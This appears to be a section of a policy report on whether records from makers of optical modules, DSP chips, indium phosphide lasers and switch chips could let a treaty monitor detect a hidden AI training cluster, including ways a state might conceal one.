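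A treaty monitor would ask for records without blocking sales of the modules, so cloud companies would have less reason to object. The United States could also require those records for access to its market, and a company that earns over 60 percent of its revenue there would have a strong incentive to provide them. But the threat would be hard to carry out while American data centers depend on the same modules, and the Chinese government could forbid its companies to comply.

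### Why assembly is hard to expand

Cignal AI argues that module manufacturing would be the hardest part of the supply chain to scale up if a ban cut American buyers off from Chinese makers. Lasers are scarce too, but most high-end ones already come from outside China, and their makers are adding capacity. Buyers would mainly lack factories that can assemble and test modules in volume, have passed customers' qualification tests, and don't belong to the banned companies. Cignal AI expects Fabrinet and other contract manufacturers would need years to replace the three Chinese companies most exposed to a ban.

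Other analysts also expect a shortage. Counterpoint Research thinks Coherent and Lumentum could not take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, because they lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging and high yields. Assembly equipment has to align the optical parts to within nanometers. Analysts cited by Caixin Global estimate that makers outside China could meet only 20 to 30 percent of demand.

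TrendForce, however, calls EMLs and CW lasers the industry's most supply-constrained components. Both could be right, since TrendForce describes the current shortage and Cignal AI considers what would happen if Chinese factories were off limits.

If Cignal AI is right, module makers are a better place to monitor than their position at the end of the supply chain suggests. A state without a module industry could not quickly build one to match Innolight, so it would probably have to order modules for a very large cluster from an existing maker. Innolight's order book covers all of 2026, according to Caixin Global, so a large secret order might delay deliveries to customers who track them closely. But shortages are constant in this market, so a late delivery would not look very suspicious.

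The difficulty of replacing Chinese makers is also weak evidence of how hard it would be to supply one cluster. The analysts were considering how to replace about half of the world's output. Caixin Global expects annual shipments to exceed 63 million modules in 2026, and the example cluster's 393,216 modules would be about 0.6 percent of that. A state that spread the work over two years would have to make about 540 working modules a day. It could tolerate far more rejects than Innolight. But unless it could salvage the parts, each rejected module would use up another DSP and another set of lasers, which the state might have to buy from foreign companies.

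## Signal-processing chips inside transceivers

Innolight and Eoptolink buy their DSPs from two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, which Counterpoint Research calls a duopoly. The two companies' records could show how many modules a Chinese assembler was able to make, but only if it had no other source of DSPs.

### What the chip does

Modules inside data centers use four-level signaling, or PAM4. In each time slot, the transmitter sends one of four voltages or levels of brightness, each standing for two bits (00, 01, 11 or 10). The older two-level method sends one bit per slot, so PAM4 doubles the data rate without shortening the slots. But within the same overall range, adjacent levels are a third as far apart as with two-level signaling, so less noise can cause a receiver to mistake one for another.

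The signal is already distorted when it reaches the module, because it has crossed 15 to 30 centimeters of circuitry from the switch chip or accelerator, according to SemiAnalysis. The DSP turns the signal into numbers, repairs it and turns it back into voltages, as Patel explains in *Marvell's DSP Dilemma* (2023). The steps are roughly these:

1. A converter measures the incoming voltage in each time slot.
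2. An equalizer removes what earlier and later slots have added to the measurement. Suppose the four levels are −3, −1, +1 and +3, and 40 percent of each level spills into the next slot. A +1 that follows a +3 then arrives as 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2, which is closer to +3 than to +1. The equalizer subtracts the 1.2 and recovers the +1.
3. A clock recovery circuit works out when each slot begins and ends. No separate wire carries the timing, so the circuit infers it from the changes in the signal and keeps moving the converter's measurements to the middle of the slot.
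4. The DSP chooses the nearest of the four levels and reads off the two bits.
5. Error correction repairs most of the remaining mistakes. The usual code adds 30 check symbols to every 514 symbols of data, which lets the receiver fix up to 15 wrong ones. The switch chip or network card normally runs this code, and the DSP can add a lighter one for the fiber.
6. The DSP sends out a fresh signal with clean levels and even timing.

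The DSP does this for both outgoing and incoming signals.

### Why faster lanes need advanced manufacturing

Check bits and other overhead raise the true rate of a 200-gigabit lane to 212.5 gigabits per second. At two bits per slot, that makes 106.25 billion slots per second, each lasting 9.4 trillionths of a second, during which light travels less than 3 millimeters.

The DSP has to finish its arithmetic at the same pace. If the equalizer combines 20 measurements to correct each one, it performs about 2.1 trillion multiplications per second. A 1.6-terabit module has eight lanes in each direction, so its DSP corrects 16 incoming signals and performs about 34 trillion multiplications per second. The chip also has to stay cool enough to work inside a housing about the size of a finger.

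Newer manufacturing processes improve DSPs because smaller transistors switch faster and use less energy per operation. Marvell says that Ara, its 3-nanometer DSP, allows 1.6-terabit modules to run on 22 watts or less. NAND Research's *NVIDIA Optics Supply Chain* quotes an Nvidia figure of 30 watts for a conventional module of that speed and attributes most of a module's power use to the DSP. A 102.4-terabit-per-second switch holds 64 such modules, so saving 8 watts on each would save about 500 watts per switch.

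However, a 200-gigabit lane does not require a 3-nanometer process. According to Marvell (2026), its first DSP with such lanes, Nova, came out in 2023 on a 5-nanometer process. Ara followed in 2024 and was shipping in mass volume by March 2026, when Marvell was also sending customers samples of several newer models. Even older factories can make DSPs with 100-gigabit lanes. In 2020 Inphi, which Marvell later bought, announced a 7-nanometer DSP for 800G modules with eight such lanes. Older chips use more power, which matters a great deal to commercial buyers, but a state building a hidden cluster could tolerate it.

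Broadcom announced Taurus, a 3-nanometer DSP for 1.6-terabit modules, on March 11, 2026. Taurus takes in data on eight electrical lanes and sends it out on four optical lanes of 400 gigabits each (Burke, 2026, *Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell*). Early customers had samples in March, and Broadcom plans volume production by 2027 (Liu, *Broadcom to mass-produce 400G single-lane PAM4 DSP by 2027*). Faster lanes reduce the number of lasers (EMLs) in a module, but each module still needs one DSP, so the number of DSPs in a cluster will change less than the number of lasers.

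### Who designs them

Market shares for the two leaders are hard to determine. *Marvell Targets AI Interconnect Market with 60–80% 800G Module Dominance* puts Marvell's share of DSPs for 800G modules at 60 to 80 percent, but the origin of the estimate is unclear. In a press release that TeleInfoToday republished, Marvell claims more vaguely that its 800G DSPs are the most widely deployed in cloud data centers and AI clusters.

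The exact split hardly affects whether the market counts as highly concentrated. If Marvell had 60 percent and Broadcom the rest, the market's HHI, a measure of concentration, would be 5,200. If Marvell had 80 percent, it would be 6,800. Even if smaller companies sold 40 percent of all DSPs, the two leaders alone would contribute at least 1,800 points, the Department of Justice's threshold for high concentration.

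A monitor would still need the smaller companies' records. MRVL Research (2026), an anonymous website about Marvell, also describes a duopoly but adds that MaxLinear is emerging as a competitor. Credo, best known for copper cables with signal-processing chips in the ends, also sells DSPs for optical modules. Patel named both in 2023 among the many companies that could weaken Marvell's position. If each of the 63 million modules that Caixin Global expects the industry to ship in 2026 had a DSP, a company with 1 percent of the market would sell 630,000 a year, more than the 393,216 needed for the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators.

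Nvidia may soon be a third large supplier. Burke mentions reports that it is developing its own 1.6-terabit DSPs and expects them to meet about half of its internal demand. Because Nvidia would be designing these chips itself, the monitor would need its production orders. Those records would add less to accelerator tracking than Marvell's or Broadcom's, since Nvidia also sells the accelerators. Marvell is not entirely independent of Nvidia either, which has invested $2 billion in it.

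All five companies have their headquarters in California, so the US government could demand records from them all. They also rely on outside foundries, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, whose production figures could be used to check those records. This would work well for finding a hidden Chinese cluster but would give China much less assurance about American ones. For example, an American operator could use modules that Coherent had assembled around Marvell DSPs, and China would have to trust the United States for both companies' records.

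### DSPs for long routes

Sales figures for "optical DSPs" can also include coherent DSPs, a different product for longer distances. Coherent modules encode data in the strength, phase and polarization of light, and their DSPs correct the distortion that builds up along a long fiber. Marvell's *Optical DSPs* gives a range of up to about 500 meters for PAM4 chips and from tens of kilometers to more than 1,000 kilometers for coherent chips. A newer type, coherent-lite, covers 2 to 20 kilometers.

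Coherent DSPs also have a different set of makers. Cignal AI names Ciena, Huawei and Nokia among the network equipment companies that have designed their own. Marvell and Cisco's Acacia were the two dominant suppliers in the market for 400G pluggable modules, and Ciena and Nokia are now competing for the 800G generation.

A state that split a training run among several sites might need coherent modules to connect them, but far fewer than the PAM4 modules it would need inside each site. Telecom companies also buy coherent modules for ordinary traffic, so a few extra orders would not stand out.

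Coherent modules also matter to a monitor because they can work over short distances. Burke writes that they are becoming a credible option inside data centers at 1.6 terabits. A Chinese operator could in principle build a cluster with Huawei's coherent DSPs and buy nothing from Broadcom or Marvell. This would be expensive and use a lot of power. It would also take a very large number of modules relative to the size of that market. Cignal AI forecasts shipments of more than 200,000 ports of the main 800G coherent type in 2026, about half of what the example cluster needs.

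### How Chinese module makers get their DSPs

Smaller Chinese module makers also depend on foreign factories for their fastest products. Gigalight, based in Shenzhen, advertises a 1.6-terabit module with a 3-nanometer DSP. The Next Platform reported that SMIC, the most advanced Chinese foundry, could not make chips finer than 7 nanometers in 2025, so the DSP almost certainly comes from abroad.

However, the designer's invoice may not name the company that puts the chip into a module. One module maker in Suzhou, which sells mainly to Chinese internet companies, made 57 percent of its purchases in 2024 from two suppliers in New Taipei City, one of them an electronics distributor. In 2025 its five largest suppliers included a trading company in Shandong province that sold it electrical chips, a category that includes DSPs. None of the five was headquartered in the United States. The module maker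 does not disclose who designed the chips or how many were DSPs. If it uses Marvell or Broadcom parts, those companies' records might show only a sale to a distributor.

A monitor would therefore also have to follow DSPs through the distributors. Records from a distributor in Taiwan might be available, but a trading company in Shandong is under the authority of the government the monitor is trying to check. The designers could partly solve this by selling only to distributors that agree to report every resale, and by refusing further orders from any that fail to report.

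The United States could go further and limit an assembler's supply of new DSPs to the number the assembler can account for. Innolight would struggle to resist this, since it has no Chinese substitute for the fastest chips. But if a dispute over the records held up Innolight's DSPs, American cloud companies would wait longer for their modules.

### Whether China could make its own

Chinese companies are catching up with foreign suppliers in optical chips such as lasers but remain far behind in advanced DSPs, according to Caixin Global. DSPs therefore seem likely to remain a chokepoint, at least for the newest modules.

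Huawei is the most obvious candidate to close the gap because it has experience with coherent DSPs. *Solution HiSilicon*, a catalog from the distributor IC-Online, lists 400G modules from HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design company. One has four optical lanes of 100 gigabits per second and eight electrical lanes of about 53, which is about a quarter of the speed of Ara's electrical lanes. The HiSilicon name on a module is also weak evidence about who designed the DSP inside.

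Manufacturing would probably not be the obstacle for modules with 100-gigabit lanes. SMIC's 7-nanometer process is of the same generation as the one Inphi chose for its 800G DSP in 2020, although the two are not identical. The DSPs would also take few wafers. If each measured 100 square millimeters, a standard wafer would hold about 640, and if half of them worked, the example cluster would need around 1,200 wafers. The accelerators would take about 2,000 wafers at the same yield, assuming each contained one 800-square-millimeter chip. A state with enough foundry capacity for the accelerators could probably make the DSPs as well.

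Designing a DSP is harder, because the converters that measure the signal are analog circuits, and an accelerator designer would not necessarily know how to build them at these speeds. Burke notes that module makers are reluctant to change DSPs once they have validated one, because qualifying a new module takes a long time. A government could order them to switch, but it would still need a working DSP.

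China's lag matters less if a hidden cluster can use slower modules. Counterpoint Research says American export controls on accelerators have kept Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters, which need only 100G and 400G connections. Sales at the Suzhou module maker are consistent with this. In 2025, 400G products brought in 55 percent of its revenue, and products at 800G and above brought in only 16 percent. If the builder of the example cluster used 400G modules, it would have to buy twice as many to keep the same bandwidth, or accept slower training.

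DSPs are therefore close to being a chokepoint for modules with 200-gigabit lanes. For 100-gigabit lanes, a monitor should assume that China either has a usable DSP or could develop one within a few years. Public evidence does not establish that a Chinese company already makes such chips in the hundreds of thousands, but a treaty might have to last a decade or more.

### What the records could reveal

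Each module contains one DSP, or six per accelerator in the example cluster, so DSPs have no advantage over modules in number. But the one-to-one match lets a monitor check the modules an assembler reports against the DSPs it buys. If an assembler bought 10 million DSPs and reported only 9 million modules, it would have to show the monitor the other million chips, in stock or as scrap.

Small gaps would be much harder to interpret because, as in the other layers, a 1 percent error in the totals could hide the example cluster, and rejected modules alone could account for that much. The monitor could narrow the search by checking each DSP model separately, since a module design is normally built around a particular chip. A shortage of 400,000 would be far more noticeable in a model that sold 2 million units than in the industry's total.

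Knowing a DSP's model would not reveal whether the buyer was training AI. Marvell's *PAM Optical DSPs* describes one product line for both AI and ordinary cloud networks, at speeds from 100G to 1.6 terabits. A monitor that followed only DSPs with 200-gigabit lanes would miss the slower chips that a Chinese cluster is most likely to use. Legitimate sales are also growing quickly. In the release on TeleInfoToday, Vlad Kozlov of the research firm LightCounting expects shipments of PAM4 DSPs to more than triple by 2029, which would make the DSPs in a cluster of a given size a smaller share of the total.

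Inspectors who found a module would have to trace its DSP through the assembler's records, which might be false. It would be better for the DSP to carry its own identification number, signed with a secret key to make it hard to copy, and for the switch to read that number through the module's management connection. Marvell already sells a telemetry system for monitoring network links, so operators are familiar with the idea of collecting data from these parts. But designers would have to add the signed number to future chips, and the millions already in use would lack it. The method would also not work for modules without a DSP.

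## Lasers and the indium phosphide they are made from

A module without a DSP still needs a light source. For links longer than about 100 meters, the source is almost always a laser grown on indium phosphide. Most of the large makers of these lasers are American or Japanese. Their records could give a monitor another outside check on Chinese module makers, provided that those module makers had nowhere else to buy lasers.

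### Two ways to produce a fast signal

Silicon is a poor light source. An electron in a semiconductor can give up energy as light when it drops from a higher energy band to a lower one. In indium phosphide it can do this directly, but in silicon it must also change momentum, so nearly all the energy turns into heat. Silicon can still guide, split and modulate light from another source. Every silicon photonics product on the market therefore needs an indium phosphide laser, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*.

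Switching such a laser on and off is the simplest way to send data, but its wavelength drifts as the current changes, which smears the pulses over long fibers. Fast modules avoid this by leaving the laser on and varying the brightness of its beam separately.

In an EML, the laser beam passes into a second part of the same chip. A voltage across that part changes how much light it absorbs, so four voltages produce the four brightness levels of PAM4. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Expansion to Drive Combined Monthly Capacity* says EMLs have very low noise and recommends them for distances over 2 kilometers.

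In silicon photonics, a CW laser shines into a silicon chip that divides the beam among several lanes. Each lane typically has a modulator that splits the light into two paths. A voltage delays the light in one path by a fraction of a wavelength. When the paths rejoin, the light waves add up or cancel depending on whether they are in step, so the voltage controls the brightness. An ordinary semiconductor foundry can make the silicon chip, and only the laser has to come from an indium phosphide fab.

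Short links can use a third type of laser, the vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser (VCSEL). It emits light upward from the face of a gallium arsenide chip and is simple enough to switch directly. Lumentum presents VCSEL arrays as a complement to its indium phosphide lasers for short links with many parallel lanes.

| | EML | CW laser with silicon photonics | VCSEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical reach | 2 km or more | 500 m to 2 km | Up to about 100 m |
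| Lasers in an eight-lane module | 8 | 2 to 4 | 8 |
| Laser material | Indium phosphide | Indium phosphide | Gallium arsenide |
| Modulator | On the laser chip | On a silicon chip from a foundry | None |

Few links inside one building are longer than 500 meters, so a hidden cluster could use either kind of indium phosphide laser. It could also use VCSELs wherever the switches were close enough. In the example cluster of 65,536 accelerators, a third of the links run between the accelerators and the bottom tier of switches. Using VCSELs for those would cut the number of indium phosphide lasers by a third. A cluster of 5,000 accelerators in a single hall might need no indium phosphide lasers at all.

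### Who makes the lasers

Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric share about 72 percent of the EML market, according to TrendForce's figures from June 2026. Broadcom and Sumitomo Electric lead in CW lasers, followed by Coherent and the Taiwanese pair LandMark and LuxNet, which TrendForce counts together. These suppliers have about 74 percent of CW capacity. Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric are the top three across both types, with a combined 55 percent.

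For a monitor, 55 percent is the more relevant figure, because a buyer who can't get EMLs can design modules around CW lasers. Laser makers can switch as well. Quartr's *Lumentum (LITE) Barclays 23rd Annual Global Technology Conference summary* (2026) describes Lumentum's capacity as interchangeable between the two types. A monitor that audited only EML sales would miss CW lasers made on the same production line.

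By market share, lasers are less concentrated than fast modules, where Innolight and Eoptolink alone have over 60 percent. The three leading laser makers' 55 percent isn't enough to show that the combined laser market is highly concentrated by the Department of Justice's standard, which is an HHI above 1,800. If the three were of equal size, the HHI could be at most about 1,750.

Tom's Hardware says that Lumentum and Coherent make most of the world's high-speed data center lasers. That is hard to reconcile with TrendForce's rankings, which leave Coherent out of the top three for EMLs and for both laser types combined. Tom's Hardware may be using a narrower definition, but a monitor that relied on those two companies would probably miss a large part of the supply.

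Location is a better reason to track lasers. All seven companies in TrendForce's rankings are headquartered in the United States, Japan or Taiwan. Some also manufacture abroad, so two governments could check the same figures. Lumentum, for example, is based in California but has important plants near Tokyo and at Caswell in Britain.

Marvell's planned purchase of Lumentum would make the laser records less independent of the DSP records. Marvell (2026) announced the deal on November 2, 2026. Semiconductor Today's *Marvell to acquire Lumentum for $115bn, expanding total addressable market to $550bn* reports that the companies expect to close it in the first half of 2028, if shareholders and regulators approve. Broadcom already makes both DSPs and lasers, so the two leading DSP designers would then also be two of the three leading EML makers. The monitor would have one fewer company to audit,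 but if someone at Marvell falsified a customer's account, the DSP and laser figures could both be wrong in the same way.

### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

Laser makers could not keep up with the growth of AI clusters. TrendForce's *AI Data Centers Ignite a Laser Shortage Wave* (2025) forecast that shipments of modules at 800G and above would grow 2.6-fold in 2026. Nvidia had reserved much of the EML capacity, partly because its co-packaged optics were behind schedule and it still needed pluggable modules. By December 2025, other customers faced lead times that ran past 2027. Many turned to CW lasers, but those were becoming scarce too, because production equipment takes a long time to arrive and the lasers need labor-intensive cutting and aging tests.

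Nvidia then invested in two of the suppliers. On March 2, 2026, NVIDIA (2026) announced a $2 billion investment in Lumentum, along with a purchase commitment worth billions of dollars and rights to future capacity for advanced lasers. The same day, Coherent (2026) announced that Nvidia would invest the same amount in it and receive similar rights to its lasers and networking products. Neither agreement is exclusive. In November, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lumentum Q1 2027* (2026) reported that a second large customer had committed to buy more than $5 billion of Lumentum's products.

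Expansion has not yet closed the gap. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* estimates that demand exceeded Lumentum's laser capacity by about 30 percent in 2025. In May 2026 Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, said the EML shortfall had grown to more than 30 percent, even though the company expected to raise output by half within a year.

Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by more than two years:

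- In April 2026 LightCounting expected it to be over by the end of the year, as Tom's Hardware reports.
- McKinsey, as cited in Borecraft's *China’s InP export trickle leaves the AI optics bottleneck intact* (2026), put the EML shortfall at about 17 percent in 2026 and expected it to last into the second half of 2027.
- In October 2026 Hurlston told Bloomberg that Lumentum had sold out until early 2029, according to 张, in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*. Six months earlier he had expected to sell out only through 2028.

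LightCounting was almost certainly too optimistic. On November 26, *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026) still described indium phosphide as tightly constrained. Hurlston benefits when investors expect a long shortage, but his claim has some substance because "sold out" refers to agreements that customers cannot cancel, as Longport's *Optical Module Giant Lumentum* explains.

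Other suppliers may catch up sooner. Coherent is moving from 3-inch to 6-inch wafers, and its chief executive says the larger wafers yield more than four times as many devices at less than half the cost. The company expected to double its internal capacity by June 2026, a quarter ahead of plan, and to more than double it again by the end of 2027. If a treaty took effect in 2029, lasers might well be plentiful by then.

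### What a shortage does for a monitor

While lasers are scarce, their makers decide who gets them. TechInsights says Lumentum had to allocate its output to key customers. A new customer asking for 3.1 million EMLs, the number in the example cluster, would stand out, and the maker could supply them only by withholding lasers from a customer with a binding contract. TrendForce reports that buyers are ordering further ahead and paying large deposits while inventories shrink. A monitor with access to the order books could see demand well before the lasers were made, and would have fewer unsold lasers in warehouses to worry about.

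A state would therefore do better to get its lasers through a company that already had an allocation. A Chinese module maker could set aside 1 percent of the lasers it bought and report them as defective. TrendForce puts the industry's capacity at 50.7 million lasers a month, so the example cluster's EMLs amount to about two days of capacity. If the cluster used CW lasers instead, they would amount to a day or less. Customers waiting months for deliveries would be unlikely to notice a shortfall that small.

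The shortage also brings in new suppliers, whose records the monitor would need. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* summarizes an August 2026 LightCounting report which found that cloud companies were increasing their optical component suppliers from two or three to between five and seven. Many of the new production lines will presumably stay open after the shortage ends, since the cloud companies will already have qualified the extra suppliers and paid for the lines.

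Vallo argues in *optical transceivers at the chokepoint of AI growth and supply chain constraints* that the industry is short of lasers reliable enough for large cloud companies, not of raw wafers. A hidden cluster could use lasers that failed those companies' tests, as long as they worked for a year or two. Makers would therefore have to account for their rejects as carefully as for the lasers they sell.

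### Indium phosphide wafers

A laser starts as part of a wafer, a thin slice of indium phosphide crystal. In a step called epitaxy, a reactor deposits layers of related alloys on the wafer. The composition of these layers sets the laser's wavelength. A fab then etches the layers into lasers, cuts them apart and tests them. Some laser makers do their own epitaxy, while others outsource it to specialists such as VPEC in Taiwan.

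Only a few companies sell bare indium phosphide wafers, including Japan's Sumitomo Electric, which also makes lasers, and the American company AXT, whose subsidiary Tongmei manufactures in China. Tom's Hardware says the United States makes no meaningful volume of these wafers.

In February 2025 China began to require export licenses for indium phosphide. Tongmei had to wait for permits, which arrived that June and August, before it could resume exporting wafers. Yang (2026), in *China squeezes InP supplies, jolting US-Taiwan optics chain*, reports that licenses were still being delayed in June 2026 and that prices had soared. abhayterminal, in *The Indium Phosphide Squeeze*, reports that wafer prices rose only 3 to 5 percent, so it is unclear how much the controls have raised costs.

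Buyers responded by seeking more reliable supplies. Borecraft writes that LandMark signed a long-term contract with Sumitomo after AXT's permits stalled, and Liu (2026), in *GCS Holdings welcomes Marvell's Lumentum deal, locks in 2027 InP supply*, reports that GCS, another semiconductor company, secured its wafers for 2027. But not all buyers are giving up Chinese wafers. DIGITIMES, the Taiwanese newspaper that published both Liu and Yang, also reported that Applied Optoelectronics, the American module maker, had arranged a long-term supply of them.

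Each side therefore depends on the other. Chinese module makers buy American and Japanese lasers, and some American and Taiwanese companies make their lasers on Chinese wafers. An exporter applying for a Chinese license normally has to name the foreign customer and the intended use, so China's Ministry of Commerce already collects some of the information a treaty monitor would want. This information could make a reporting agreement more balanced, because the United States and Japan could tell China how many lasers their companies had sold, and China could compare that with the wafers those companies had bought.

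The comparison would be rough because laser makers can also buy wafers from Japan, and the number of good lasers per wafer varies a great deal. China would learn little about where the lasers went, so it still could not tell whether an American operator had built an undeclared cluster. China can also use the same licenses to identify buyers and to block sales. A laser maker that had waited months for a permit would have good reason to avoid Chinese wafers, and if enough did, China would lose the information.

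Wafers are also easy to hide. If each EML takes up 0.2 square millimeters, a 3-inch wafer holds about 20,000. If an inexperienced maker got only a tenth of them to work, the example cluster would need about 1,600 wafers, weighing around 20 kilograms in total.

Tracking indium would not work because those wafers would contain only roughly 16 kilograms of it. The world refined about 1,100 tonnes in 2025, 69 percent of it in China, according to US Geological Survey figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Most indium goes into the transparent coatings on display screens.

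### Chinese laser makers

A Chinese cluster could escape all of these checks if China made good enough lasers itself. Chinese module makers still buy high-end EMLs abroad, but Caixin Global reports that domestic companies such as Yuanjie are closing the gap with investment from Innolight. The Chinese government wants domestic companies to supply 45 percent of high-end EMLs for 200-gigabit lanes by 2028. In May 2026 DIGITIMES reported that Huawei had also invested in a startup making indium phosphide chips.

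The target may slip, as industrial targets often do. Hurlston says new laser capacity takes three to five years to build, although Lumentum hopes to be faster by converting a former gallium arsenide plant in North Carolina. It announced the conversion in March 2026 and expects production to ramp up around 2028. A Chinese company might convert a similar plant about as quickly, but it would also have to learn to make the lasers.

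Meeting even a small part of the target would matter for a treaty, though, because it could supply an undeclared cluster. Vallo cites a forecast of more than 10 million 1.6-terabit modules in 2026. If Chinese companies make 70 percent of them and each has eight EMLs, they need about 56 million lasers a year, and 45 percent of that is 25 million. The example cluster would need about 1.6 million if it used 800G modules with four 200-gigabit lanes. Meeting the target would therefore supply about 16 such clusters a year, and making only 3 percent of the 56 million lasers would supply one.

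A state could also avoid the lasers that are hardest to make by using CW lasers with silicon modulators. CW lasers have no modulator on the chip and are easier to make, so Chinese companies are probably further along with them. The silicon modulators don't require the most advanced foundries. Vallo cautions that silicon photonics has its own difficulties, such as getting light from the laser into the silicon chip and finding faulty chips before packaging. These matter most to a company that has to ship millions of modules at a profit, and China's large module industry has many engineers who have dealt with them.

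Lasers for 200-gigabit EML modules are close to a chokepoint today, but lasers as a whole are not, and even the EMLs may stop being one before 2030. China is further behind in advanced DSPs than in lasers, so a Chinese cluster with fast modules would probably still depend on foreign DSPs after it no longer needed foreign lasers. The DSP designers' records would therefore remain useful as a check for longer than the laser makers' records.

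### Lasers on the six tests

The main advantage of monitoring lasers instead of modules is that the United States, Japan and Taiwan have authority over most of the supply and would have little reason to help China conceal a cluster. As with DSPs, this gives China much less assurance about American clusters. Lasers have no fewer makers than modules, and a state has more ways to replace them, with VCSELs on short links and domestic CW lasers on longer ones.

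Lasers do worst on quantity, since each module contains two to eight of them, depending on the design. An assembler that bought 8 million lasers might have made 1 million modules with eight EMLs each, or 4 million with two CW lasers each, every laser being shared among four lanes. The monitor would have to know the type of laser and the design of every module before it could compare the number of lasers with the number of modules, whereas one DSP nearly always means one module.

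Uses outside AI are a smaller problem. Hurlston says telecom customers used to order lasers in the hundreds, while Nvidia and the large cloud companies want hundreds of millions. He is simplifying, but data centers clearly dominate demand for fast lasers, even if not all of those data centers are AI clusters.

A single laser is very hard to trace because the chip is about the size of a grain of sand, sits inside the module, and has no memory to store a serial number. Numbering the wafers would be more practical. If the laser maker recorded which wafer each batch came from, and the assembler recorded which batch went into each module, inspectors could use a module's serial number to trace its laser back to the wafer. Both companies already have some reason to keep such records, which help them find the cause of failures.

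Numbering wafers would cut the items to track for the example cluster from 3.1 million to a few hundred or a few thousand, but the monitor would then have to trust the reported yield. On 1,000 wafers with 20,000 lasers each, understating the yield by one percentage point would hide 200,000 lasers. That is enough EMLs for about 4,000 accelerators, or enough CW lasers for up to 17,000. An inspector could catch this by checking the test machines' logs, because the maker has to test every laser to learn which ones work.

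## Switch chips

A cluster needs far fewer switch chips than modules or lasers, and four American companies design most of the fast switch chips. However, ordinary cloud providers buy the same chips, and Huawei designs its own.

### How the port count sets the number of tiers

A packet reaches the switch chip as electrical pulses. A circuit at the edge of the chip, called a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), splits the signal on each fast lane into slower streams that the rest of the chip can process. The chip reads the packet's destination, looks up the right port in a table, stores the packet briefly if that port is busy, and sends it out through another SerDes.

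A switch chip's bandwidth is its number of lanes times the speed of each lane. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 has 512 lanes of 100 gigabits per second, or 51.2 terabits per second. Tomahawk 6 doubles this to 102.4 terabits, with either 512 lanes of 200 gigabits or 1,024 lanes of 100. A switch builder can group the lanes into a few fast ports or many slow ones, so the same Tomahawk 6 can serve 64 ports at 1.6 terabits, 128 at 800 gigabits or 512 at 200 gigabits. Engineers call the number of ports the radix. Morgan (2026) writes in *Marvell Brings Radix, Low Latency, And Bandwidth To Bear With Teralynx T100* that radix has become as important as bandwidth and delay.

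Three tiers of *k*-port switches can connect *k*³/4 accelerators without bottlenecks, which is how the example cluster reaches 65,536. Two tiers can connect only *k*²/2, because each top switch connects to *k* bottom switches, each of which serves *k*/2 accelerators.

| Ports per chip | Most accelerators with two tiers | Most accelerators with three tiers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 64 | 2,048 | 65,536 |
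| 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |
| 256 | 32,768 | 4,194,304 |
| 512 | 131,072 | 33,554,432 |

The Next Platform describes a network that gives each of 131,072 accelerators one 200-gigabit link. Tomahawk 6 has 512 ports at that speed, so the network needs only two tiers of switches, with 512 chips at the bottom and 256 at the top. Tomahawk 5 has 256 such ports, so the network needs three tiers, with 1,024 chips in each of the lower two and 512 at the top. The Tomahawk 5 network uses 2,560 chips in total, 3.3 times the 768 needed with Tomahawk 6.

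For other clusters, a monitor can estimate the number of switch chips from bandwidth alone. The top tier needs as much bandwidth as all the accelerators together, and each lower tier needs twice as much because it has links both up and down. A two-tier network therefore needs three times the accelerators' total bandwidth, and a three-tier network needs five times. The accelerators in the example cluster have 800 gigabits per second each, or about 52,400 terabits per second in total.

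| Network for 65,536 accelerators | Switch chips | Accelerators per chip |
|---|---:|---:|
| 51.2-terabit chips, three tiers | 5,120 | 13 |
| 102.4-terabit chips, three tiers | 2,560 | 26 |
| 102.4-terabit chips, two tiers | 1,536 | 43 |

To use only two tiers, the builder has to split each accelerator's port into four 200-gigabit links and run them to four parallel networks. In September 2026 Broadcom said it had finished designing Tomahawk 7, which doubles the bandwidth again, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. The two-tier version would need only 768 of these chips.

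### The product families

Four companies design most of the fast switch chips sold outside China:

- **Broadcom** sells Tomahawk chips for networks within a data center and Jericho chips for joining clusters in different data centers. A state that split a training run among several sites might want both. In MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, chief executive Hock Tan says that Tomahawk 6 had been shipping for over a year and was still the only 100-terabit Ethernet switch chip on the market.
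- **Nvidia** has three families. Spectrum chips use Ethernet, the standard that ordinary data centers also use. Nvidia unveiled the latest, Spectrum-6, in July 2026, as reported by Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia pushes Spectrum-6 Ethernet into gigascale AI factories*. Quantum chips use InfiniBand, a competing standard that Nvidia controls. NVSwitch chips connect accelerators within a rack.
- **Cisco** puts its Silicon One chips in its own switches. It announced the 102.4-terabit G300 in February 2026.
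- **Marvell** sells Teralynx chips. Its 100-terabit model, the T100, was about to go out to customers as samples in July 2026.

TSMC manufactures the latest switch chips for Broadcom, Marvell, Cisco and Nvidia, so a monitor could check each company's sales against TSMC's production records. According to LightCounting, quoted in Lightwave's *AI demands drive 51.2 Tbps chips forecast to surpass $2B*, Cisco and Nvidia mainly sell their chips inside finished switches, while Broadcom and Marvell sell bare chips. An invoice from Cisco or Nvidia may therefore list the data center operator as the buyer, but one from Broadcom usually lists a switch builder.

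A switch can contain several chips, so a count of switches can understate the number of chips. TrendForce's *InfiniBand vs Ethernet* (2025) gives a bandwidth of 115.2 terabits for Nvidia's Quantum-X800 switch and 28.8 terabits for the Quantum-3 chip, which implies four chips per switch.

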